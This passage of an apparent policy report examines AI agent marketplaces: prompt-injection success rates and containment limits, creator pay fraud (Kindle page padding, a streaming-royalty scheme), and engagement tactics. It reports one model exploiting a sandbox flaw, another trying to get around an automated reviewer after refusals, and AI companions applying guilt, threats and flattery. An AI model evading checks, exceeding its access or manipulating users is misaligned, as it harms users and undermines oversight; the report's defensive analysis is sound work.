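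The closest test to the email summarizer involved OpenAI's dots, personal agents that can read and act on their users' mail. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks written by another AI. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded, though if they were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 5,500. OpenAI also had the attacking AI revise individual emails based on the dot's reactions, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

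Even a very low success rate matters when an attacker can send email for almost nothing. On Gray Swan's benchmark, single attempts to hijack Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. At that rate, an email sent to a million inboxes with summarizers would hijack about 1,000 of the summarizers. The real number could be far higher or lower, because the benchmark averages many attacks on many tasks, and a single email might work on nearly every copy of an agent or on none.

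Attackers who can practice against the target do much better. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and let it make 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 57 percent of attempts succeeded without injection protections and 13 percent with them. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real conditions, since criminals can rarely practice on the exact system they target.

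All the successful attacks in that test were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers when Anthropic's safety filters block a request to Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. A Poe creator who switches a summarizer to a cheaper model may likewise make the summarizer much easier to hijack.

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reported. Willison similarly criticizes products that claim to stop 95 percent of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. His objection applies less to the best models, which now do far better than that, but it still applies to the weaker models that many agents use.

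### Five limits on a running agent, and what they cost

Containment has worked well against leaks where platforms have used it. Willison lists more than a dozen products from which researchers extracted data through prompt injection, and notes that the vendors fixed nearly all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route the data had taken out.

**Narrow permissions** might let the summarizer read only one day's mail and prevent it from sending or deleting any. A successful attack would then expose one day's mail instead of ten years' worth, but the user could no longer ask what the landlord said about the deposit in March.

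**Lists of allowed destinations.** The software around the agent can block it from contacting any address that is not on a list. This works even if a message has fooled the model, because the model does not make the decision. The list also blocks legitimate addresses that nobody thought to add, such as a shop's parcel-tracking link. An attacker could still collect data through an approved destination that accepts it from anyone, such as a large email or file-sharing service, by having an account there.

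**Isolation.** In a sandbox, the agent's code can access only the files for its task. Skills need this more than browser extensions do, because browsers already confine extensions, while skills usually run with the agent's full permissions. A sandboxed summarizer can't read the passwords on the user's disk, but it also can't check the user's calendar for a clash unless someone gives it access. Isolation doesn't protect the data the agent has been given to work on. Sandboxes also have flaws, and an outside tester caught Fable 5.1 exploiting one to read files it should not have reached, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

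The agent can **ask the user to confirm** before it sends anything. According to *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026), ChatGPT may show the user what information it would transmit and ask for approval, or block the transfer. Asking takes time, and an agent that has to ask cannot finish its work overnight.

Separating trusted instructions from untrusted text can limit the damage from prompt injection. For example, an agent can settle its plan before it opens any mail, so that nothing in the mail can add a step. Another design, which tianpan.co (2026) describes, uses two models. One reads the raw mail but has no private data and can't send anything. It passes only fixed items, such as the sender, the date and whether a reply is due, to a second model that can act. Microsoft's FIDES tracks the flow of information to block injection by fixed rules instead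 of relying on the model's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. All these designs make the agent less flexible, because a user who says "handle whatever needs handling" is asking it to take its next steps from the mail, which the separation prevents.

The task often makes one of Willison's three conditions unavoidable, so course slides from UT Austin advise designers to choose a limit that removes a different one. The table shows how far each limit protects the summarizer's user.

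| Limit | Dishonest creator | Hostile message | Compromised update or supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss | Reduces the loss, if an update cannot widen them |
| Allowed destinations | Stops the leak, unless the creator's server is on the list | Stops most leaks | Stops the leak, unless the supplier's server is on the list |
| Isolation | Protects other files, not the mail | Protects other files, not the mail | Protects other files, not the mail |
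| Confirmation by the user | Works if the user recognizes the request as odd | Works if the user recognizes the request as odd | Works if the user recognizes the request as odd |
| Separating trusted from untrusted text | No help, since the creator writes the trusted part | Stops most leaks | Helps only if the tampered part counts as untrusted |

Allowed destinations do the most across the three columns, and they fail when a recipient on the list is the problem.

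### Whether users read what they approve

The usual objection to confirmation is that people click "approve" without reading. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a "consent gap" between what users approve and what a skill then does. Users accept a whole skill without reviewing its abilities, and they tire of later requests. According to UT Austin's slides, prompts "fail under fatigue."

Few people would keep reading approval requests carefully when almost all of them are harmless. If a summarizer agent asked for approval 40 times a day and an attacker caused one of those requests each year, the user would see about 14,600 requests a year and should reject only one. A single approval can also cover too much. In December 2025, the security group Cato CTRL demonstrated that a skill that claimed to make GIF images could install ransomware, because the user's approval of the skill let it download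 and run code without asking again.

Confirmation can still work if the agent asks rarely and about the right things. OpenAI tests its models in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions, with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent and its rate of data exfiltration from 14.1 to 8.8 percent. The newer GPT-6 Astra also made fewer unauthorized transactions with the policy, but its exfiltration rate stayed about the same, at 4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it.

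The difference between money and data is probably that a model can easily tell when a purchase needs approval. It may not notice that an ordinary reply to a colleague contains something private, in which case it never asks. These tests measure how the models behaved, so they are weak evidence about how a tired person responds to an approval request, which is the question here.

AI companies have begun to let models, rather than users, decide whether an agent may take certain actions. Anthropic's coding agent now defaults to "auto mode," which uses a classifier to block potentially dangerous actions. OpenAI has a similar system, Auto-review, which uses a second model to judge certain commands. Automated review avoids user fatigue, but it works only if the agent accepts refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around Auto-review in 5 percent of the test runs in which it had been refused, while GPT-6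 Astra never did. OpenAI found Auto-review slightly weaker when it was unclear what the user had authorized.

The objection therefore seems right about frequent, routine requests but overstated for rare ones. If a summarizer asked for approval only before its first message to a new address, the user would have a real decision to make.

### An agent whose job is to send data out

Some supporters of containment would skip vetting because they think a hostile agent under tight limits can do little harm. The claim holds up well for an email summarizer that cannot send anything, but it is harder to defend for an agent whose job is to send data out.

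Liu, Wang and colleagues found a cloud backup skill with 2,847 downloads that stole login credentials. A backup skill has to read the user's files and copy them elsewhere, but this one also collected passwords and other credentials and sent them to an outside address disguised as a backup service.

Narrow permissions could have limited the skill to the user's documents and kept it from the credentials, though it would still have had the documents. The other limits would have helped less. A list of allowed destinations would have had to include the backup service, which was stealing the data, and a sandbox would have had to let the backup out. A user who had just asked for a backup would have approved the request to send one, even after reading it carefully. Separating trusted from untrusted text would not have helped, because no stranger's message was involved.

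Agents like this are common enough to matter. The same researchers sorted a sample of 1,218 skills by purpose and found that 234 connected to outside services and 45 handled email, messages or notifications. The sample was not representative, so the true share may differ, but agents that send things are probably not rare in a marketplace whose customers want help with errands.

Containment works much better if the user chooses where the data goes. If the summarizer emails a weekly digest to the user's accountant, the user can enter the accountant's address and the platform can block every other one. Neither a dishonest creator nor a hostile message could then redirect the digest. When the data has to go to the creator's own server, as it does with the backup skill, limits on the agent can't control what happens to the data after it arrives, so the platform still has to vet whoever runs the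 server.

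## What happened where creators were paid by use

Limiting an agent's access does not stop its creator from inflating its use to earn more. Amazon has paid outside creators by use for e-books and later for voice apps, and music services pay artists by use too. Agent marketplaces have little payment history, so these cases are the best guide to how creators respond.

### Alexa Developer Rewards

Alexa Developer Rewards is the closest precedent, because it paid outside developers for the use of their conversational software. Amazon began in May 2017 by paying developers of popular Alexa games, and soon added six more categories, including health, education and productivity, in the US, the UK and Germany. It later added a children's category and more countries.

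Each month Amazon picked winners from the Alexa skills with the highest engagement; developers did not apply. According to Amazon's *Earn Money with Alexa Developer Rewards*, it considered minutes of use, new and returning customers, sessions and other factors, then emailed each winner an amount. It gave no formula there, so developers could not calculate how much another thousand minutes would earn them. This made it hard to plan a business around the rewards, but it also made the gains from cheating uncertain.

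Amazon advertised the success of one developer who made more than $25,000 in six months and another who earned almost $1,500 within a month of launching a second skill, but most developers earned nothing from the program. When the program closed, an Amazon spokesperson said that fewer than 1 percent of developers were using it or a companion program of free cloud credits.

Amazon began shrinking the pool of money for Alexa developers in 2020, while trying to stem Alexa's losses, and ended the payments in June 2024. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Stop Paying Developers to Create Apps For Alexa* (2024) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the paid skills generally made little money for Amazon. The rewards came from Amazon's budget for attracting developers, not from subscriber fees. A platform can easily cut such payments, and OpenAI's earnings pilot for custom GPTs may have had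 the same weakness.

The program's effect on safety is much less clear. Amazon's published criteria covered engagement and category choice but did not include privacy or complaints. Amazon also advised developers to keep their content fresh, because "dynamic content that changes regularly can bring people back." Such content also lets a skill's answers change without another review. The rewards may have encouraged it, but the Alexa studies described earlier did not separate skills that earned rewards from the rest. A fair test would compare skills that earned rewards with those that narrowly missed out, which would require Amazon to disclose whom it paid.

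### Kindle Unlimited and the unit of pay

Amazon's e-book subscription shows more clearly how creators behave when they know the payment formula. Readers now pay $11.99 a month to borrow as many books as they like, up to 20 at a time. In October, Amazon renamed the service from Kindle Unlimited to Kindle Plus (McNeal, 2026, *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus*) but kept the rules. Authors, most of them self-published, share a fund whose size Amazon sets each month.

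At first Amazon paid authors a flat fee whenever a subscriber borrowed a book and read a tenth of it. The fee was $1.33 to $1.40 in the system's last months, and it was the same for a short story as for a 500-page novel. The Authors Guild's *Kindle Unlimited Royalty Pool Will Be Paid Per Page Starting July 1* reports that, as a result, some writers flooded the service with short works and excerpts and even published books one chapter at a time. An author who cut a 300-page novel into ten parts could collect ten fees from a reader who read three pages of each.

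In July 2015 Amazon switched to paying authors by the page. The Authors Guild expected this to hurt poets and children's authors, whose books are short. The change also led to "book stuffing," in which authors filled out an e-book with unrelated text. The Kindle could not detect whether anyone had read a page. The security writer Bruce Schneier explains in *Amazon Unlimited Fraud* that it recorded the furthest page a reader had reached, so an author who persuaded readers to jump to the end could be paid for the whole book.

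GeekWire reported on a romance author, published as Chance Carter, whose title story made up less than a fifth of one e-book. Carter's other novels filled the rest, and the last page had a free offer. According to Axios' *What we're reading* (2018), a 3,000-page book, the longest Amazon allows, could earn about $14 per reader, or just under half a cent a page. At that rate, an ordinary 300-page novel earned about $1.40, almost exactly the old flat fee, and padding it to 3,000 pages multiplied the payment by ten.

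Amazon responded in 2018 by limiting bonus material to about 10 percent of a book, improving its measurement of pages read and removing Carter's e-books. According to its *Royalties in Kindle+*, Amazon now pays only the first time a subscriber reads a given page and forbids authors to reward readers for reading, including with money, gifts or contest entries. The first-read rule caps what an author can earn from one account reading one book.

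Amazon paid authors from a fixed fund, so other authors bore most of the loss and Amazon had little of its own money at stake. Nate Hoffelder, the blogger who exposed Carter's books, thought they were at worst a nuisance to readers. A company that runs AI agents has a stronger reason to act because it pays for the computing behind every fake message.

The Kindle record suggests that creators will inflate whatever the platform counts. If a platform paid per conversation, the bookkeeper could split one budget review into five short chats. If it paid per message, the bookkeeper could spread one answer over five replies. This padding uses real readers or users, but music streaming has had to deal with a cheaper method that uses fake listeners.

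### Michael Smith's automated listeners

Music services typically pay royalties from a pool funded by a percentage of their revenue. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, took millions of dollars from these pools between 2017 and 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes how he opened thousands of paid accounts in false names, used software to play his own songs on them continuously, and collected the royalties.

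In October 2017 Smith counted 1,040 accounts, each able to play about 636 songs a day by streaming nonstop. At his estimate of half a cent a play, the 661,440 daily plays would bring in $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. That is roughly $95 a month per account. Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues point out that the scheme worked because each account generated more in royalties than its subscription cost (*Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, 2025).

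Smith also needed far more songs than he could write, because heavy play of any one song attracted attention. From 2018 an AI music company supplied them, soon thousands a week. In one month of 2023 his accounts generated 80.9 million plays, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

The industry suspected Smith early. One distributor warned him about a suspicious song in March 2018 and moved to withdraw his releases that October. A streaming service accused him of fraud in March 2019. He denied everything, and in 2023 he was still promising another distributor that he would not manipulate plays. The distributors and services knew who he was, but one company's suspicion did not stop him from using the others.

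Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He agreed to forfeit more than $8 million (Music Business Worldwide, *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*), though the indictment had alleged that he took more than $10 million. On October 6 a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026). A Danish court had already sentenced a man to 18 months for inflating plays of 689 tracks, and a higher court raised his sentence to 24 months in 2025.

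Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had little effect on other artists. Prosecutors and industry groups disputed this, but it may be nearly true of any single artist. Ghosh and colleagues cite an estimate that streaming fraud costs the industry $300 million a year, or about 1 percent of the $27.6 billion that music streaming took in during 2023. The small individual loss is part of the problem, because an artist who loses 1 percent of a royalty check has little reason to investigate.

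### Three payment rules and the price of faking use

Smith's profit depended on how the services turned plays into money. Agent platforms can choose among three rules:

- **Pooled payout:** payment = pool × (uses of the creator's agents ÷ all uses on the platform)
- **Per-use price:** payment = price per use × creator's share of the price × uses of the creator's agents
- **User-based payout:** payment from each subscriber = part of the fee set aside for creators × (that subscriber's uses of the creator's agents ÷ all that subscriber's uses), added up over all subscribers

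Under the user-based rule, a subscriber's fee goes only to the creators whose agents that subscriber used, so heavy users have no extra influence over where other people's fees go.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month and send 1,000 messages. It puts half the fees, $1,000,000, into a pool for creators, so each of the 100 million messages earns 1 cent. A dishonest creator opens fifty accounts for $1,000 and has each one send 3,000 messages to the creator's own agent. Those 150,000 messages earn the creator about $1,500, for a profit of about $500.

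If the creator charged 1 cent per use, the fake users would have to pay it themselves, so the 150,000 messages would cost $1,500. A creator who keeps 90 percent, as on MeshCore, would get back $1,350 and lose $150 to the platform. Sending more messages would increase the loss.

Under the user-based rule, $10 of each fake account's $20 fee goes to creators. The creator gets all of it, because the account uses nothing else, but $1,000 in fees still returns only $500. The return is the same however many messages the accounts send.

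| Rule | Cost of the scheme | Income | Result with paid accounts | Result if someone else pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled payout | $1,000 | About $1,500 | Gains $500 | Gains $1,500 |
| Per-use price, creator keeps 90% | $1,500 | $1,350 | Loses $150 | Gains $1,350 |
| User-based payout, half the fee to creators | $1,000 | $500 | Loses $500 | Gains $500 |

The last column shows the main weakness of the safer rules. A thief with stolen cards has no costs, so he profits under every rule. Free accounts add nothing under the user-based rule, because there is no fee to divide, but they work as well as stolen cards under a pooled payout that counts free use. They are also profitable under a per-use price if the platform gives new users free credit and pays creators when those users spend it. A platform could close both gaps by paying only for use that a customer has paid for.

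The user-based rule can pay a thief more than the pool would for fake messages from a hijacked account. If the subscriber has sent no messages this month, a single fake one earns the whole $10, whereas in the pool it would earn a cent. The rule still limits the thief to one subscriber's fee per account, which is the protection Ghosh and colleagues wanted.

A marketplace also needs to compare its referral fee with the price of a subscription. Poe has offered creators up to $20 for each new subscriber, and if a subscription cost less than the fee, a creator could profit by subscribing under invented names.

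### How bad fake use can get in a pool

Ghosh and colleagues show that the user-based rule is fraud-proof, meaning that nobody can profit by paying for fake users, and that a pooled payout is not. They also prove that finding suspicious activity under a pooled payout is NP-hard, so no known method is sure to do it quickly on a large platform. They propose a variant of the user-based rule that resists fraud equally well and is fairer in what creators earn per play.

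Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, defends the pool. The test used by Ghosh and colleagues places no limit on how much a fake account can play, but a real platform would notice the most extreme accounts and remove them. Yu therefore asks how much use a fake account can generate undetected. For a creator with hardly any real users, cheating pays only if:

undetected uses per fake account > average uses per real account × (cost of a fake account ÷ part of a fee that goes to creators)

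In the example this is 1,000 × ($20 ÷ $10), or 2,000 messages a month. If the platform can reliably catch any fake account that sends more than that, the scheme never makes money.

Successful creators need more fake messages per account to break even, because their fake messages reduce the value of their real ones. A creator with half of all use on the platform would break even only at 3,000 messages per account. Yu concludes that creators with the least real use start cheating first and the largest creators start last.

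Yu also finds that fake use is limited, because each fake message makes every message worth less. He calls this reassuring, but the limit can be high. If fake accounts in the example could send 3,000 messages each, cheating would stay profitable until there was almost one fake message for every real one. Each message would then earn about two-thirds of a cent, and honest creators would have lost a third of their income. Actual losses in music seem to be far smaller, perhaps because most artists do not want to cheat or do not know how.

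Smith's fake accounts support Ghosh and colleagues more than Yu, at least for the early years. A service that let one account play 636 songs a day was not keeping fake listeners close to average use. Fake use of AI agents is even harder to detect, because another AI can write plausible messages to them, while Smith's software only had to play songs.

User-based pay would also suit the household-budget helper better. If a family sent it four messages a month and used no other agent, the bookkeeper would earn 4 cents from that family under the pool and $10 under the user-based rule. But user-based pay can make income erratic, since the $10 would fall to $5 if the family sent another four messages to a recipe agent. It also gives creators a reason to keep users away from rival agents. Yu cites earlier models in which artists and platforms can both do better under the pool, so the choice depends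 on more than fraud.

### What the remedies cost honest creators

A platform that keeps a pooled payout needs other defenses.

Checking the identity of everyone who receives money is probably the best of these measures. It burdens honest creators less than checking everyone who publishes, since hobbyists who want no money can skip it. Amazon did something similar with Alexa, where winners had 90 days to supply payment and tax details or lose the reward. Cooke includes "know your customer" checks by streaming services and distributors among the industry's defenses. In Yu's model, identity checks work by making each fake account more expensive, but that applies to checks on users, which are more intrusive. Checks on payees make it harder for a banned creator to collect under a new name. They would have done little about Smith unless the companies had shared what they knew.

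Delaying payment gives the platform time to notice fake use and cardholders time to report stolen cards. It also makes the scheme more expensive to start. If the platform held each month's earnings for three months, the creator with fifty accounts would spend $4,000 before the first $1,498 arrived. The burden on honest creators depends on their costs. A creator whose agent runs on Poe's own models can wait, because Poe pays for the models. A creator who pays an outside data service $300 a month would have to spend $1,200 before the first payment, which may be too much for someone working alone.

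Clawback, which means taking back money after discovering fraud, has the poorest record of the remedies because the money is often gone by then. Withholding payment is much easier. Smith told the court he hoped to repay the $8 million by working in audio production after prison. Amazon pursued several authors and marketers through arbitration, and GeekWire reported a $75,000 award against one e-book marketer accused of inflating reader numbers.

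Clawback also raises the question of who was responsible for the fake use. Anyone can send messages to the budget helper, including a rival who wants the platform to punish the bookkeeper. Fans can inflate use too. The band Vulfpeck released an album of silent tracks and asked fans to stream it while they slept, so the accounts belonged to real people but nobody was listening.

A cap on the paid use of each account limits what cheating can earn. In the example, a platform that paid for at most 2,000 messages per account per month would eliminate the scheme's profit, even if it detected no cheating. The cap would have little effect on the budget helper, which nobody needs 2,000 times a month, but it would hurt a language tutor whose best students practice for hours every day. The platform could reduce that harm by setting the cap well above what most real customers use, but a cap above 2,000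 would leave some profit in cheating.

A minimum threshold, below which a creator earns nothing, is the worst choice for small creators. Yu examined Spotify's threshold and concluded that, unless such a threshold is very high, it either fails to deter fraud or harms all artists. Suppose the platform pays nobody who receives fewer than 10,000 messages a month. The creator with 150,000 fake messages would still be paid, while the bookkeeper, with 6,000 real ones, would lose $60.

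The threshold may even give the bookkeeper a reason to cheat. Spending $40 on two fake accounts to send 4,000 messages would raise the bookkeeper's income from nothing to $100, whereas without the threshold it would only earn back the $40.

### Whether paid creators fear a ban

Supporters of usage pay reasonably reply that a creator who earns a living on a platform has more to lose from a ban than one who earns nothing, so pay should make creators behave better.

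The threat of a ban deters creators with a large honest income. Suppose a creator earns $500 a month honestly and expects that to last two years, for a total of $12,000. The fifty-account scheme would add about $500 a month. If the platform catches 5 percent of cheats each month, the expected loss from cheating is $600 a month, which exceeds the gain. A newcomer who earns $20 a month has only $480 to lose over two years, so the expected loss is $24 a month. The threat is therefore weakest for the creators who are most tempted to cheat in Yu's model.

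In Yu's model, the largest creators cheat last because fake use dilutes their own earnings. The model contains no bans, so this finding does not support the objection.

In these cases, however, the risk of a ban did not prevent cheating. Smith's income from the scheme was fraudulent from the start, so a ban could not take away an honest living, and several accusations did not stop him. Gaughran, in *Kindle Unlimited*, names other romance authors whom Amazon removed for padding books and similar tricks, and says they belonged to the same circle as Carter. Carter risked a long list of e-books and lost them all. These authors may have reasoned that their income depended on the padding anyway. But such cases are a biased sample, since creators who stayed honest because they feared a ban leave no record.

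How well a ban deters creators also depends on whether it lasts. Smith moved between distributors, and a creator who can return a week later under another name loses very little. Checking payees' identities would make bans last, which would strengthen the objection.

Creators who would lose the most from a justified ban would lose just as much from a wrongful one. Authors in Kindle Unlimited are especially exposed, because Amazon requires the books they enroll to be exclusive to it. An agent platform could hold the disputed earnings and leave the agent available while it investigates. A false alarm would then delay the creator's income without driving away the agent's users.

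## Whether usage pay rewards manipulative agents

Creators can earn more usage pay without faking usage, either by making an agent better, as the platform hopes, or by getting real people to use it more than they need to. An agent can stretch one answer over several replies, ask pointless follow-up questions, flatter users or manipulate their feelings. A creator can also word a tool's description so that other agents choose to call it more often. Fraud controls would miss these tactics because the use is real.

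### Why paying for one task can spoil another

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages, even when they could measure output and workers would respond to incentives. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, that employers can measure some much better than others, and that paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. A school that paid teachers by test scores, for example, would get more drilling and less of the teaching that tests miss.

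In the simplest case, with one task the employer can measure and one it can't, their result comes to this:

best rate of pay = (value of measured work − value of unmeasured work × displacement) ÷ (1 + allowance for risk)

Displacement is how much unmeasured work a person gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The allowance for risk is included because an erratic measure makes income erratic. This allowance can shrink a positive rate but cannot make it negative.

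Suppose an hour that the bookkeeper spends attracting more messages is worth $10, an hour spent checking the budget helper's accuracy is worth $30, and each extra hour on messages takes half an hour from checking. The net value of an extra hour on messages is then $10 − $30 × 0.5, or −$5, so the platform should not pay by the message at all. If each extra hour took only six minutes from checking, the net value would be $7 and some usage pay would make sense. In this model, whether to pay by usage depends on how much time the paid work takes from unpaid work such as checking. A fixed sum works only if people would do a reasonable job without a bonus, out of pride or habit.

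### Applying the argument to someone who only writes instructions

The builder of a custom GPT or a Poe prompt bot does not control the model, only what it is told to do. Applied to such a creator, the argument needs four premises:

1. The platform can measure use but not how much the user benefits.
2. Raising use comes at the expense of benefiting the user.
3. A creator can raise use just by changing the instructions.
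4. Creators respond to what the platform pays for.

A platform can usually measure usage better than it can measure benefit to users. It can count exactly how many messages a budgeting agent received, but not how many late fees the agent helped a family avoid. Ratings and complaints give some indication of benefit, and so does a per-use price, since users can stop paying.

Making an agent prolong conversations takes little time away from making it accurate. Teachers have to divide limited hours between tasks, but in under a minute a creator can tell an agent to end every reply with a question, then spend the rest of the day checking its accuracy. The conflict arises during the conversation, because the agent cannot both deal with a user's electricity bill in one reply and stretch the task over six.

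*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models a similar setting, in which creators compete on a platform that rewards engagement and can attract it with quality or with tricks that take less effort. In the model, making the tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of the content. People tolerate tricks only in material that is otherwise worth their time, so creators who rely on tricks have to supply some quality too. A marketplace that banned pointless follow-up questions might therefore shorten conversations without improving its agents.

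Experiments support the premise about instructions, more strongly for some methods than for others. The premise that creators respond to pay is the least tested for AI agents. Kindle authors responded when they knew the payment formula, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of agent creators under different payment rules.

### Emotional pressure at the end of a conversation

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how apps that offer an AI friend or partner reply when users say goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six popular apps, using an AI model to write the human side of the conversation. On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies applied emotional pressure, such as guilt about leaving or a hint that the companion had something more to tell. Rates ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59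 percent on PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, applied such pressure.

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, sold no premium extras, so its record fits the idea that revenue shapes behavior. But it is a single app, and it differs from the others in purpose as well as in how it earns money. On Character.ai, users write the characters, so the pressure there could have come from a character's author, the company's model or both, and the audit did not separate these sources.

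The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral goodbye or one of five kinds of pressure from the audit, and people could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they'd be to stop using such an app.

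| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something left to tell | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Refusal to let the person go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea not to abandon the companion | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

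The curiosity hint produced about 3.4 extra messages per farewell. At a cent a message, adding that one instruction would earn a creator about $340 more per 10,000 farewells. People who saw the cruder tactics, the refusal or the plea, were much more inclined to quit, but the hint did not have this effect. Competition between agents may therefore eliminate the cruder tactics but not the hint.

Curiosity and anger explained why people stayed and sent extra messages, while ratings of enjoyment did not. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the farewell. In three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43 percent the person was being polite. A platform that paid by the message would pay the creator for each attempt to leave, and a user charged per use would pay for it.

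These experiments probably overstate what a creator could earn under a per-use price, because participants paid nothing for the messages. They also lasted only minutes and measured whether people intended to quit, not whether they did. In another experiment by the same researchers, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, so its effect does not seem to depend on an established relationship.

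Research on longer relationships is more recent. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed to escalate the relationship. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited some participants from people who had posted about their relationships online, so the study can show that companions behave this way but not how often.

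*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), which covers a set of randomized trials with 3,534 people, helps explain why continued use is a poor sign of benefit. It reports that models adjusted to seek a relationship became less enjoyable over four weeks, even as people's intention to seek AI companionship grew. Using AI over that period had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. Under usage pay, a creator would profit from users' growing wish to return whether or not they still enjoyed using the agent.

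### When longer conversations are worse, and when they are not

The company behind Chai tested selecting chatbot replies for engagement in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). It trained a scoring model on signs of interest in past chats, such as whether the user wrote back. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score. In live tests on groups of at least 10,000 new users, compared with the same chatbot without the scoring, conversations were up to 70 percent longer and more than 30 percent more users kept coming back.

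The chatbot was small and is long out of date, but the method would work with any model. It needs a second model to choose among replies, so the creator of a Poe server bot could use it but the creator of a prompt bot could not. A prompt-bot creator could more crudely publish dozens of variants and keep whichever held people's attention longest, without deciding to manipulate anyone.

Chai's tests cannot show whether users were better off. Its developers assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating, which is reasonable for entertainment but not for a budget helper, since a one-line answer might serve the user best.

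Longer conversations can also be more satisfying for users. *Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement with Conversational Interfaces* (2024) reports that when a voice assistant that guides people through tasks added unrequested interesting facts, conversations grew 37 percent longer and satisfaction ratings rose 40 percent. Users said they liked about two-thirds of the facts. Extra questions don't reliably keep people talking, either. The team behind a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition expected longer conversations if it asked eight opening questions instead of three, but the change made almost no difference in about 1,800 rated conversations (*Alquist 2.0*, 2020).

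A platform that capped the length of replies or banned follow-up questions would hurt some good agents. Comparing agents on the same task would work better. If most budget helpers report a coming overdraft in one reply and one takes six, the platform should review that agent's instructions.

### Flattery and the return visit

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49 percent more often than other people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. Those who got the flattering model became about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They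 also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people rated the flattering responses 9 percent higher in quality.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a marketplace creator's situation. The researchers gave three versions of an AI the same instructions on tone and style, but told one to agree with people's opinions, one to stay neutral and one to push back. When 500 people tried all three without labels, 54.6 percent most wanted to keep talking to the one that agreed, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the one that pushed back tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

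Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. By the end, people using the flattering version were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people using the neutral version. The difference was small, and they did not spend less time with others, but the version people liked better had the worse result.

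It is less clear whether flattery would increase a creator's pay. In the two user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people trusted an objective AI less than an ordinary one and were less satisfied with it, but they exchanged about as many messages with it. They averaged 3.57 messages per discussion with the objective AI, 3.38 with the ordinary one, and 3.28 with the most flattering one. Average satisfaction was highest with the ordinary AI. People also seem to want only so much praise. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that replies seemed warmer as they moved from critical to affirming, but in most situations seemed less warm once they became fawning. In conflicts in personal relationships, however, warmth rose again at the most extreme level.

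Flattery would therefore earn creators money mainly by bringing people back, but these studies measured whether people wanted to come back, not whether they did. A creator paid by usage has a reason to make an agent slightly too agreeable. Excessive flattery would probably earn less, except perhaps from people distressed about a relationship, who are most at risk from bad advice.

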